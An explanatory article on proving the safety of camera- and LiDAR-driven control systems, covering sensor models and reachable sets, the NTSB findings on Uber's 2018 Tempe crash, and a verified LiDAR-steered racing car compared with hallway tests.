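# The safety of learned perception in robots: cameras, LiDAR and what verification has to model

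## How a camera or LiDAR comes to steer a machine

Many cars, robots and aircraft now steer by learned perception. A camera or laser scanner records the surroundings, a neural network turns the recording into an estimate of what is where, and a computer steers or brakes based on that estimate. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on examples, not from a programmer. Engineers who want to prove that such a machine is safe have good equations for how a car moves but none for how a street turns into an image, and much of the research tries to work around that gap.

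### What the sensors deliver

A camera's lens focuses light from the scene onto a chip with a grid of light-sensitive cells. During an exposure lasting milliseconds, each cell builds up charge in proportion to the light that falls on it. The chip then outputs one number per pixel for a grey picture, or three for a colour one. These numbers measure brightness rather than distance, so software has to infer distance from apparent size, perspective and movement. A small car nearby and a lorry far off can cover the same pixels, and a shadow can be as dark as a hole in the road.

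A LiDAR (short for "light detection and ranging") measures distance directly by firing a short laser pulse and timing the echo. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so if the echo arrives 200 nanoseconds after the pulse, the light has travelled about 60 metres out and back, and the surface is about 30 metres away. Pulses in many directions make up a scan, which is a long list of points, each with a distance and a direction. Automotive units commonly produce several hundred thousand to a few million points a second. The measurement goes wrong when a shiny surface deflects the pulse or smoke reflects it back early.

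Cameras produce far more data. Notes on an October 2025 talk by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president of AI, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, list seven cameras, each taking 36 five-megapixel pictures a second. That is about 1.26 billion pixels a second, from which the software has to produce two numbers, steering and acceleration. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving*, treat the volume of multi-camera data as a computing bottleneck. Smaller systems shrink the pictures first. According to comma.ai's 2026 release notes, *openpilot 0.11*, the driving model in openpilot, its open-source driver-assistance software, trains on two views of 128 by 256 pixels in three colours, five times a second, which is still close to a million numbers a second.

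The quantities that determine whether a car hits something are few compared with the readings from a camera or LiDAR. Researchers call these quantities the state, s, and the sensor's output the observation, o. For a car braking towards a stationary obstacle, the state can be just the distance to the obstacle and the car's speed. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies this braking problem with images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Even at that size, the controller's input, which includes the speed, has 1,025 entries for a grey image or 3,073 for a colour one. With 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible grey images has 2,467 digits.

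Most of the variation between pictures comes from the environmental conditions, e, rather than from distance or speed. These include the height of the sun, rain, the colour of the obstacle, and headlights reflected in a wet road.

### Why hand-written rules gave way

It is hard to write rules by hand for recognizing a pedestrian in an image. A rule might look for an upright shape of a certain height at a given distance, with two moving legs, but it could miss someone who is under an umbrella or crouching to tie a shoe. Each exception needs another rule, and the rules start to contradict one another. Rules for how to drive once the software has found the pedestrian have the same problem. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) call this the long-tail problem: rare situations never run out, and engineers can spend years on special cases that human drivers handle without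 thinking. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, similarly says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that driving is not a task "where you can just enumerate a set of variables".

Engineers avoid this enumeration by training the network on many recorded pictures, each paired with the right answer (a labelled pedestrian, or what a human driver did next). An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's constants until its outputs come close to those answers. Nebot and Berrio Perez trace camera-only steering to a system called DAVE in 2004 and to NVIDIA's successor in 2016, both of which could handle only fairly simple driving. They credit later progress mainly to larger datasets, with millions of hours of recorded driving.

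A trained network is harder to understand than a rule such as "brake hard if the obstacle is nearer than 20 metres", because nobody can inspect its few million constants and predict how it will respond to fog it hasn't encountered.

### Two ways to build the machine

In a modular design, a perception network estimates the state or lists the objects present, and separate software decides what to do. Amazon-owned Zoox uses this design in its robotaxis. Zoox (2026) divides its driving software into localization (where the vehicle is), perception (what is around it), prediction (what other road users will do), planning and control. An additional collision check, with its own perception and algorithms, examines the planned path and can intervene. The vehicles have no steering wheel, and they began carrying paying passengers in Las Vegas on 10 August 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox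 to begin paid rides following first-of-its-kind regulatory approval* (2026).

An end-to-end controller goes from observation to action without explicitly estimating the state in between. openpilot works this way, with a human driver supervising. The version tested in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) takes pictures from a wide and a narrow camera and outputs a desired curvature and a desired acceleration. One network condenses the pictures to roughly 700 bits, and a second computes the action from the last two seconds of those summaries. The software draws lane lines on the driver's screen but does not use them to steer. About 500 users drove with two versions of the system for about two months and had it switched on for roughly half the distance.

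That field test was end-to-end only for steering, while a conventional cruise control with radar set the speed. By the 2026 release, the network could also set the speed in what comma.ai calls Experimental mode. The company reports that users of its test version now prefer this mode to the conventional cruise control.

Some systems fall between the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), for instance, describes a system whose parts are trained together as one network but which still outputs explicit objects that other software can check. Such intermediate estimates matter for a proof because engineers can compare them with the truth and define a perception error, such as how many metres too near or too far an object is placed. A pure end-to-end controller produces no such estimates, so engineers can examine only its actions.

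### One turn of the loop

Three equations describe either kind of machine:

o = h(s, e)

u = C(o)

s′ = f(s, u)

The sensor, h, turns the state and the conditions into an observation. The controller, C, turns the observation into an action, u. In a modular design, C contains the perception network and everything after it. The dynamics, f, turn the present state and the action into the next state, s′. The sensor then observes the new state and the cycle repeats, which is why engineers call it a closed loop. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same notation, and most work in the field uses some variant of it.

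In this example, a car is 20 metres from a stationary obstacle and moving at 12 metres a second, about 43 kilometres an hour. In the braking benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues use, the control loop runs every 0.05 seconds. The braking command u ranges from 0 to 1, and the car slows at 2.53 + 5.40u metres per second squared. The benchmark's controller is a trained network, but this example uses a simple rule instead so that the arithmetic is easy to follow. The car brakes just hard enough to stop 5 metres short of where the obstacle appears to be.

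Suppose the perception network estimates the distance from the camera image exactly right. Stopping from 12 metres a second within 15 metres takes a deceleration of 12² / (2 × 15) = 4.8 metres per second squared, which requires a command of u = 0.42. After one step of 0.05 seconds, the car has moved 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 metres and slowed by 4.8 × 0.05 = 0.24 metres a second. The new state is a distance of 19.4 metres and a speed of 11.76 metres a second.

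If the network instead places the obstacle at 26 metres, 6 metres too far away, the rule gives a deceleration of only 3.43, the command drops to 0.17, and the new state is 19.4 metres and 11.83 metres a second. The speed after this step is only 7 centimetres a second higher than with the correct distance. If the same 6-metre error persists at every step, however, the rule sets the braking to stop the car one metre beyond the obstacle, and the car hits it at a little under 10 kilometres an hour. If the error varies randomly from frame to frame, sometimes too far and sometimes too near, most of it cancels and the car probably stops in time.

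### What counts as a proof

Simulating that run shows what happens from one starting state in one set of conditions, but a proof has to cover all the starting states and conditions together. The usual tool is the reachable set, which contains every state the system can get into from a given set of starting states. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which is to compute a reachable set for each time step and check that none contains an unsafe state. In the braking problem, the unsafe states are those where the distance has fallen to zero, and the car must also eventually stop.

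Exact reachable sets can rarely be computed, so analysts compute an over-approximation, a simpler shape that contains the true set and may be larger. Suppose the car starts between 19.8 and 20.4 metres away, moving at between 12.0 and 12.3 metres a second. Suppose also that an analysis of the network has shown that the braking command will lie between 0.35 and 0.50 for every picture the camera could take from there. Combining the extremes gives a distance between 19.19 and 19.80 metres and a speed between 11.74 and 12.08 metres a second one step later.

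That box contains every state the car can reach, along with some that it can't. For example, to be at 19.19 metres the car must have started at the top speed, 12.3, and no permitted command could have slowed it to 11.74 within one step. The next step still starts from the whole box, including the unreachable states, and the benchmark runs for 238 steps. Better methods avoid some of this error by tracking which distances go with which speeds. Akinwande and colleagues also work backwards from the collision, computing which states could lead to one, because the backward sets are sometimes tighter. Error still builds up with the number of steps in either direction.

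An analysis is sound if, given a correct model, it never calls an unsafe system safe. Over-approximation gives soundness but leaves some cases undecided. If the over-approximated set stays clear of the collision, so does the true set, because the larger set contains it. If the larger set touches the collision, the car may be dangerous or the approximation may be too loose, so analysts record the case as unresolved unless they can find a concrete run that crashes. When the model itself comes from a finite sample of data, as it does for Peper and colleagues, soundness holds only with a chosen confidence.

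Much of the research on verifying neural networks examines the network alone. A typical result is that changing each pixel by up to one per cent cannot shift the distance estimate by more than a metre. This is useful, but it does not establish whether the car stops. Tests by Goff and colleagues show that a network's accuracy on recorded video can be a poor guide to how well it drives. They trained one driving network purely to copy recorded human driving, and two others inside a simulator, where each network's own actions determined the next picture. The copying network had the smallest average error on recorded video (0.361, against 0.369 and 0.394). But when the networks steered in a separate simulator, it passed only 5 of 24 lane-centring tests, while the other two passed all 24. Its small mistakes had moved the car into positions that careful human drivers never get into, where it received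 pictures that its training had not covered.

A perception network can also be badly wrong about an obstacle 60 metres away without causing harm, if its estimate improves while there is still room to brake. Only an analysis of the closed loop can show that such an error is harmless.

### Why the sensor is the hard part

The dynamics f come from mechanics, and the controller C, however large, is a known list of arithmetic operations. But nobody can write down h for a real scene. Akinwande and colleagues note that a camera has no closed-form description. A true equation would have to include the shape, position and reflectance of every surface in view, every light source, the state of the air and the dirt on the lens, all updated at each moment.

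Physics offers partial formulas. The pinhole model gives the position in the picture of a point in space, and ray tracing calculates how far a laser beam travels before it hits a wall. Geng and colleagues accept that such models are easy to compute with, but object that they miss real sensor behavior, such as the stray reflections of LiDAR rays. Zoox faces the same limit in practice. Synthetic simulation has trouble accurately reproducing some perception-sensitive situations, so the company stages them with real vehicles on closed courses.

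The camera itself computes h, but each picture covers only one state under the conditions of that moment. The proof must cover every picture that could arise from any distance between 19.8 and 20.4 metres in any permitted weather, and even a million photographs would leave gaps in that range. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) starts from the point that verification needs a map through which whole sets of states can pass, which the real camera does not provide.

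Researchers therefore replace the camera with a substitute, often a learned image generator, and their proofs apply to that substitute. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they measure how closely generated images resemble held-out ones but have no theorem connecting the generator to the camera. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) criticises earlier closed-loop proofs, for both cameras and LiDAR, for ignoring the difference between an idealised sensor model and the data a real sensor would record. Other researchers work without a formula for the image generator. *Bridging Dimensions* (2023) assumes only that some fixed generator exists, and approximates the whole vision-based controller with simpler ones that act directly on the state.

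Even with a perfect formula for h, sets of pictures would be hard to compute with. The obvious way to describe such a set, giving each pixel a range, leaves out how pixels change together. Consider a toy network that adds up 1,024 pixels, half with weight +0.01 and half with weight −0.01, and suppose that a passing cloud can brighten or darken the whole picture by up to 0.05. The two halves cancel, so the output does not change. An analysis based only on each pixel's range must also cover the case where the positive half brightens while the negative half darkens, so it allows the output to move by 0.51 in either direction. Almost all the pictures in the set it covers look like television static and would never come from a camera on a real road.

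Real networks have many layers of such sums, and the slack compounds across layers and then across time steps. Splitting the ranges into smaller pieces tightens the result but multiplies the computation. A realistic sensor model tends to be too big to analyse, and Akinwande and colleagues treat this conflict between realism and tractability as the main obstacle in the field.

### The kinds of noise in h

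Some of the variation in an observation is random. A camera cell collects slightly different amounts of light in two identical exposures, and the timing of a LiDAR echo jitters. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) models this by adding a noise input to the sensor map, with inexact LiDAR distances as its example. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives each state, under fixed conditions, a probability distribution over observations instead of a single observation. Independent random errors are the mildest kind because averaging reduces them. Averaging over 20 frames reduces a typical error of one metre per frame to about 22 centimetres.

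Errors can also depend on the state. A car at 30 metres a second moves 30 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, so its pictures blur more than a slow car's. LiDAR rays glance off a surface at some angles and return cleanly at others. A single worst-case bound applied everywhere overstates the error in most states, so Geng and colleagues divide the states into regions with a separate bound for each, which gives tighter reachable sets.

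Correlation over time is more dangerous, as the braking car showed. Suppose a detector misses the obstacle in one frame out of ten. If the misses are independent, it will miss 20 frames in a row, a full second, about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If it instead misses frames only in thick smoke, but misses every frame there, and a tenth of all approaches happen in thick smoke, it will miss 20 in a row on one approach in ten, even though its error rate per frame is the same. Reuters' *Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026) mentions a software recall in July 2026 after one of the company's robotaxis struggled to detect heavy smoke at an emergency scene.

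How much this matters depends on the type of proof. Akinwande and colleagues let the lighting take any value in its range at each step, regardless of its value at the step before. Real lighting does not vary this freely, but steady lighting is one of the sequences they allow, so a worst-case proof still covers it, though the bound is somewhat looser. By contrast, a probability calculation that assumes independence between steps can be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

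Finally, the sensor can have a fault, such as mud on the lens, a mount knocked out of line or a cable that drops every other frame. Carmakers usually handle these faults separately from the limits of perception. Zoox, for example, follows the functional-safety standard ISO 26262 for its hardware and injects faults to check whether the vehicle still reaches a safe state. A proof about the loop covers a fault only if the model of h includes it, and some faults are hard to notice from the observation alone. A frozen camera keeps delivering a sharp, plausible picture of the road, but at 12 metres a second the vehicle is 12 metres from where the picture was taken after one second.

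## The 2018 Tempe crash, in which a detected pedestrian was repeatedly reclassified

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 driving itself along North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was testing its own driving software with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the system reported no sensor faults during the trip.

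### What the car recorded

The Volvo carried a LiDAR on its roof, eight radars (which measure distance and speed with radio waves) and eleven cameras. Uber's software combined their data and labeled each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history, a record of where the sensors had already found it, and from a goal that came with its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane.

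Herzberg was crossing from the car's left. The radar supplied the first label in the table, and the LiDAR supplied the rest.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
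| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the paths the software predicted for Herzberg crossed the car's. The software then planned to steer around what it treated as a stationary object, passing on the right, the side Herzberg was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later, that manoeuvre was no longer possible. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour (63 kilometres an hour).

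### How the software lost her path

Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. A single position gives no direction or speed, so the predicted path went back to "stationary" for most of the label changes in the table. The software never assigned a goal to an object labelled "other", and ignored it unless it was already in the car's way.

The discarded history would have shown Herzberg moving across the road. She had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact and had reached the edge of the car's lane by 1.5 seconds before. The left lane is 13.6 feet (4.1 metres) wide, so she was walking at roughly 1.7 metres a second, and two positions taken half a second apart would have differed by almost a metre.

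Lost history explains only part of the prediction error. The software classified her as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough for her to walk nearly two metres towards the car's lane. It had a usable history for most of that time but still predicted a bicycle riding along the left lane, apparently because it gave more weight to the goal it had assigned to the bicycle than to the sideways movement.

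Even with the right label, the software might not have predicted that the pedestrian would cross the road, because it did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted the crossing from her observed movement, but only if it had kept detecting her and labelling her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to allow pedestrians the goal of crossing anywhere.

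Uber then reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version labelled Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a companion document on the car's software, that version contained other changes, so the rerun can't show how much the retained history contributed.

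### Why it did not brake hard

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds and about 22 metres before impact. Stopping from 43 miles an hour (19.3 metres a second) in that distance requires a deceleration of 19.3² / (2 × 22), or about 8.5 metres per second squared. Police found in tests that the car could brake at about 9 on that road, but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7.

Uber had also programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, before any emergency braking, because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During the pause, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the driver had a chance to take over. The software did not alert the driver when the pause began. If the danger remained after the pause and the car could still prevent a collision within its braking limits, it braked. If it could not prevent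 the collision, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

The pause probably mattered less than it seems to, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Deceleration could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so full automatic braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. A rough calculation suggests that with this limit but no pause, the car would still have hit Herzberg at between 30 and 35 miles an hour. Also making the limit four times higher, as Uber later did, lowers the estimate to the low twenties.

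The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulated system began braking only 1.4 seconds before the original impact, but slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the simulation left out sensing, the hardest step to model. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, is better evidence of how the sensors perform. In that test, a standard XC90 approaching a moving dummy with a bicycle either avoided it or slowed significantly.

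### The safety driver and the company

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before. The road had street lighting, and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

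People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and the NTSB faulted Uber for not planning around this. Uber's test cars had covered that route about 50,000 times, and this driver had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. The company had cameras facing its drivers but seldom reviewed the recordings. In autumn 2017 it had also reduced the number of employees in each car from two to one. The remaining employee had to both watch the road and log unusual events on a tablet. Fortune (2019) reports that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two employees per car.

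Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and the company trained them for this, but the software they supervised could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing there. The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing causes, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, which methamphetamine may have affected.

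### What accuracy per frame leaves out

Engineers often score a perception network by the share of frames it labels correctly, but that score can be badly misleading for a planner like Uber's, which discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. Suppose a network processes ten frames a second while a pedestrian crosses for four seconds. If it labels her a bicycle in all 40 frames, its accuracy is zero, but the planner keeps all four seconds of tracking history. If it mislabels her in every fifth frame, its accuracy is 80 per cent, but the planner never has more than four consecutive frames to work with. If the same eight errors all come at the start, the accuracy is still 80 per cent, but 32 unbroken frames follow.

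A persistent error endangered the braking car, but scattered errors can be worse for a planner that discards an object's history whenever its label changes. The Tempe recordings contain both patterns. The correct label never appeared in 5.6 seconds, which suggests that the errors had a lasting common cause. The NTSB attributes the missing label to the absence of a crosswalk where Herzberg was crossing, which did not change during the approach. The wrong labels also kept changing, and each change erased the object's history.

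A model of the closed loop has to represent this memory. The simple controller u = C(o) acts only on the present observation. A car that tracks objects needs something closer to

u = C(o, m)

m′ = g(o, m)

where m is what the software has stored about each object and g is the rule for updating it. Uber's rule for discarding history belongs in g. An analysis that only bounded the error in Herzberg's position, frame by frame, could find every frame acceptable and still miss the failure, since the LiDAR could locate her well while g threw away the evidence that she was moving.

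### Proving a network correct without a definition

A proof that the network always labels a pedestrian as a pedestrian would need a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the network should do, and nobody has one for "pedestrian". The specification would have to pick out, from all possible images or LiDAR scans, exactly those that contain a pedestrian. It would also have to settle whether to count someone pushing a bicycle, someone on a scooter or a child in a pushchair. The labelled examples used in training can't replace a specification, because they don't define the correct label for any other input.

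In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) described verification as taking three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. They suggested stating that property for the whole vehicle, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving. That requirement can be stated without referring to pedestrians or neural networks. In a 2017 revision, they wrote that formally specifying the learned component "may be unnecessary".

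A later version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* is more careful. It recommends starting with a property of the whole system and deriving from it a partial specification for the perception component.

The Tempe figures show how such a derivation could go. At 45 miles an hour, under Uber's limits on how hard the car brakes and how quickly the braking builds up, the car needs about 42 metres to stop. If an object will be in the car's lane when the car reaches it, the software must predict this at least 42 metres ahead, plus a safety margin, however it classifies the object. Uber's software failed this requirement because at 42 metres, a little over two seconds before impact, it was predicting a bicycle travelling along the next lane. Later researchers turned this idea into perception contracts, which set bounds on the perception error instead of defining the objects.

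Specifying the whole system does not remove the difficulty entirely. The specification still has to define "any object", because a car that keeps its distance from drifting steam or a plastic bag will brake constantly, and Uber delayed the brakes because it feared false alarms. The proof also needs a model of what people may do. If a pedestrian on the kerb can step out at any moment in the model, hardly any car passing at speed is provably safe. Seshia and colleagues warn that models this permissive produce so many spurious failures that verification becomes useless. If people in the model cross only at crosswalks, the proof may succeed, but it does not cover the crash on Mill Avenue, where the pedestrian was crossing outside a crosswalk.

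They suggest that the design method identify which assumptions about the environment the proof relies on, and that the vehicle check those assumptions as it drives. They had done this only in simple cases. In Tempe, one checkable assumption would have been that an object keeps its label from one moment to the next. The system changed Herzberg's label several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, and a car that slowed in response would have had more than 50 metres to do so. Whether such a check is practical depends on how often labels switch in ordinary traffic, since each harmless switch would also slow the car.

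## A racing car that steers by LiDAR, with every ray written as an equation

In an empty hallway with straight walls, a LiDAR's readings can be calculated with basic trigonometry, whereas nobody can write down the sensor map h for a street like North Mill Avenue. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, used such a hallway to test the limits of a full closed-loop proof. They wrote an equation for every ray, trained neural networks to steer an F1/10, a one-tenth-scale car built for an autonomous racing competition, and tried to prove that it would stay clear of the walls. They then drove the real car.

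### The hallway and the car

The modelled track is a loop of hallways joined by right-angled right turns. The state has four quantities: the car's position (x and y), its speed v and its heading θ. For the dynamics f, the team used the bicycle model, a standard simplification that merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another. With the constants they measured for their car, it becomes

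dx/dt = v cos θ

dy/dt = v sin θ

dv/dt = 1.633 × (2.4 − v)

dθ/dt = (v / 0.45) × tan u

The action u is the angle of the front wheels, at most 15 degrees either way, and the axles are 0.45 metres apart. The throttle is fixed, so the car settles at about 2.4 metres a second. At that speed, with the wheels fully turned, it takes just over a second to round a corner. The model leaves out sideways slip, which the team found made little difference at low speed.

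The end-to-end controller takes LiDAR distances and outputs a steering angle ten times a second. The goal is to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip in the middle of the hallway never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall for 7 seconds. In that time, the car makes 70 steering decisions as it reaches top speed, takes the first turn and gets about halfway down the next hallway.

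### One equation per ray

A full scan from the car's LiDAR has 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart, spanning 135 degrees on each side of the heading. Each ray reports the distance to the first surface it meets. If a wall is at perpendicular distance d, and the ray makes an angle φ with that perpendicular, the two lines and the wall form a right-angled triangle, and the reading is

o = d / cos φ

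Which wall the ray meets depends on its direction. Let β be that direction, measured from the line of the first hallway, with negative angles to the right. It is the car's heading plus the ray's fixed angle on the car. In the turn there are four walls within reach, and the formula splits into four cases:

o = d_right / cos(90° + β), if β ≤ β_inner

o = d_back / cos(180° + β), if β_inner < β ≤ −90°

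o = d_front / cos β, if −90° < β ≤ β_outer

o = d_left / cos(90° − β), if β > β_outer

The angles β_inner and β_outer are the directions from the car to the inside and outside corners of the turn. The car's position and heading determine everything on the right-hand side, so this is a complete formula for h. It does not include any environmental conditions e.

Even when the formula is exactly right, dividing by a cosine causes trouble because it makes some readings very sensitive to the car's heading. Suppose a wall is 0.75 metres away. A ray 10 degrees off the perpendicular reads 0.762 metres, and if the car turns so that the ray is 11 degrees off, it reads 0.764, a change of about 2.5 millimetres. A ray 80 degrees off the perpendicular, pointing almost along the hallway, reads 4.32 metres. One more degree takes it to 4.79, a change of about 47 centimetres, which is nearly 200 times as large.

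A reachable set always contains a range of headings. If the headings span one degree, the analysis has to give the network distances that span half a metre for some rays. The network may then return a wide range of steering angles, which makes the next set of headings even wider.

An earlier paper, *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018), also modelled LiDAR mathematically to verify a neural controller, but Ivanov and colleagues note that its LiDAR had a fixed orientation. With a fixed orientation, each cosine is a constant and the reading is proportional to the distance from the wall. When a car turns, the cosines change with its heading.

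### Why more rays mean more cases

Near a corner, the reachable set may include some positions and headings from which a ray hits the front wall and others from which it hits the left wall. Each wall gives a different equation, so the analysis has to include both cases. Ten such rays could give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but only 11 are geometrically possible, because the rays are in order around the car and only those on one side of the corner can hit a given wall. But each of these 11 cases leads to its own set of next states, which can split again a tenth of a second later.

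Denser scans make verification harder. Ivanov and colleagues used 21 rays over 230 degrees, 11.5 degrees apart. At that spacing, one degree of uncertainty in the car's heading usually leaves no doubt about which wall each ray hits near a given corner. In a full scan, about four rays would be ambiguous. They describe the complexity as growing exponentially with the number of rays.

Their verification tool, Verisig, rewrites the network as differential equations and combines these with the equations for the car and the rays. A second program, Flow*, then computes the reachable sets, representing each as a polynomial plus an error interval. To limit the error, the team cut the starting strip into slices 0.5 centimetres wide and verified each one separately, narrowing the slices to 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres if the proof failed.

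Of twelve controllers with 21 rays, seven passed, four ran out of time and one crashed the tool. A slice took between 1 and 2.5 hours on average, and each controller needed 40 or 100 slices. One controller with 41 rays passed, at an average of more than three hours a slice, but 2 of its 100 slices had not finished after 24 hours, so the proof strictly leaves 4 millimetres uncovered. The tool could not verify a larger 41-ray network or either of the 61-ray networks. The practical limit was therefore about 40 rays out of 1,081.

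For the controllers that passed, the neural network took between 5 and 12 per cent of the computing time, and the authors attribute most of the rest to the sensor model. One network with 128 neurons in each of its two layers took less than half as long to verify as one with 64 in each, because its rays produced fewer cases.

### The real hallway

The team then ran the twelve 21-ray controllers in a real hallway that had the same dimensions as the model but also had reflective surfaces, which the model left out. Each controller drove ten 7-second runs with most of those surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a much weaker requirement than the 30-centimetre margin in the proof.

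Half the controllers came from a reinforcement-learning method called DDPG and half from its successor, TD3. Both methods learn by trial and error in simulation, but TD3 learns more stably because it trains two networks to predict future rewards instead of one.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, verified (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not verified (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
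| TD3, verified (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not verified (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All (12) | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

In the covered runs, verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91 per cent) and unverified ones in 45 of 50 (90 per cent), so knowing whether a controller had passed would not have helped anyone predict a crash. These figures don't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification was "strongly correlated with safe performance". A controller that the tool left undecided may still be perfectly safe, and the covered runs do suggest that the ray equations are roughly right when nothing reflects. But verified cars still hit the wall six times, and Ivanov and colleagues trace the remaining crashes to LiDAR faults that covering the surfaces had not eliminated.

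With the surfaces uncovered, safety depended far more on the training method than on whether a controller had passed verification. The two verified DDPG controllers were safe in 0 and 2 of their ten runs, worse than the four DDPG controllers that had failed verification. All six TD3 controllers were safe in nine runs out of ten.

How hard each controller was to verify may have been more informative than whether it passed. The five verified TD3 controllers passed with 0.5-centimetre slices, while the two verified DDPG controllers needed 0.2-centimetre slices. According to the paper, needing thin slices suggests that a network may react sharply to small changes in its input, and the simulated paths of such networks did vary a lot with the starting position. But all six DDPG controllers were hard to verify and none of the TD3 controllers ran out of time at 21 rays, so the experiment can't separate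 the effect of smoothness from that of the training method.

### Missing rays

When a shiny surface deflects a pulse and no echo returns, the LiDAR reports its maximum range, which is 5 metres in this study. If the wall is 0.75 metres away, that ray is wrong by more than 4 metres, and a controller trained on right-angled turns can treat the reading as the opening of the next hallway.

For four controllers, the team reproduced the crashes in the simulator by deleting five rays at random around the turn. The DDPG controller that had been safe in none of its uncovered real runs was safe in 24 per cent of simulated ones. Another DDPG controller, safe in 4 of ten real runs, was safe in 51 per cent of simulated runs, and two TD3 controllers, each safe in 9 of ten real runs, were safe in 75 and 83 per cent. The controllers ranked in the same order as in the hallway. The first controller had passed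 verification, and Verisig's proof was correct, but it assumed that every ray comes back.

*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) studied the F1/10 car again, adding uniform random noise to each of the 21 distances. That noise still does not model the effect of a metal strip on the wall, which removes several neighbouring rays together on every lap.

*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* went further by learning the reflections from 115 recorded runs of the 2019 experiment. A classifier takes the car's position and heading and the ideal scan, predicts which rays will fail, and sets those to the maximum range. A second network is meant to correct those rays before the scan reaches the controller. With both models included, the researchers proved that one of the TD3 controllers takes the turn safely from anywhere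 in a 20-centimetre-wide starting range.

The proof needed 8,236 slices averaging about three hours of computing each, or 2.8 years if run one after another. Each slice split into 6.9 branches on average, because the classifier's result for a ray was often undecided. The verified classifier got the whole scan right only 87 per cent of the time. Larger classifiers reached 98 and 100 per cent, but the proof did not use them.

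The learned model also overestimated the safety of the worst controller, which was safe in 29 per cent of simulated runs but had crashed in all ten real ones. The researchers used all 115 runs for training, so they had no separate recordings to test the classifier on. They left driving the repaired car for future work.

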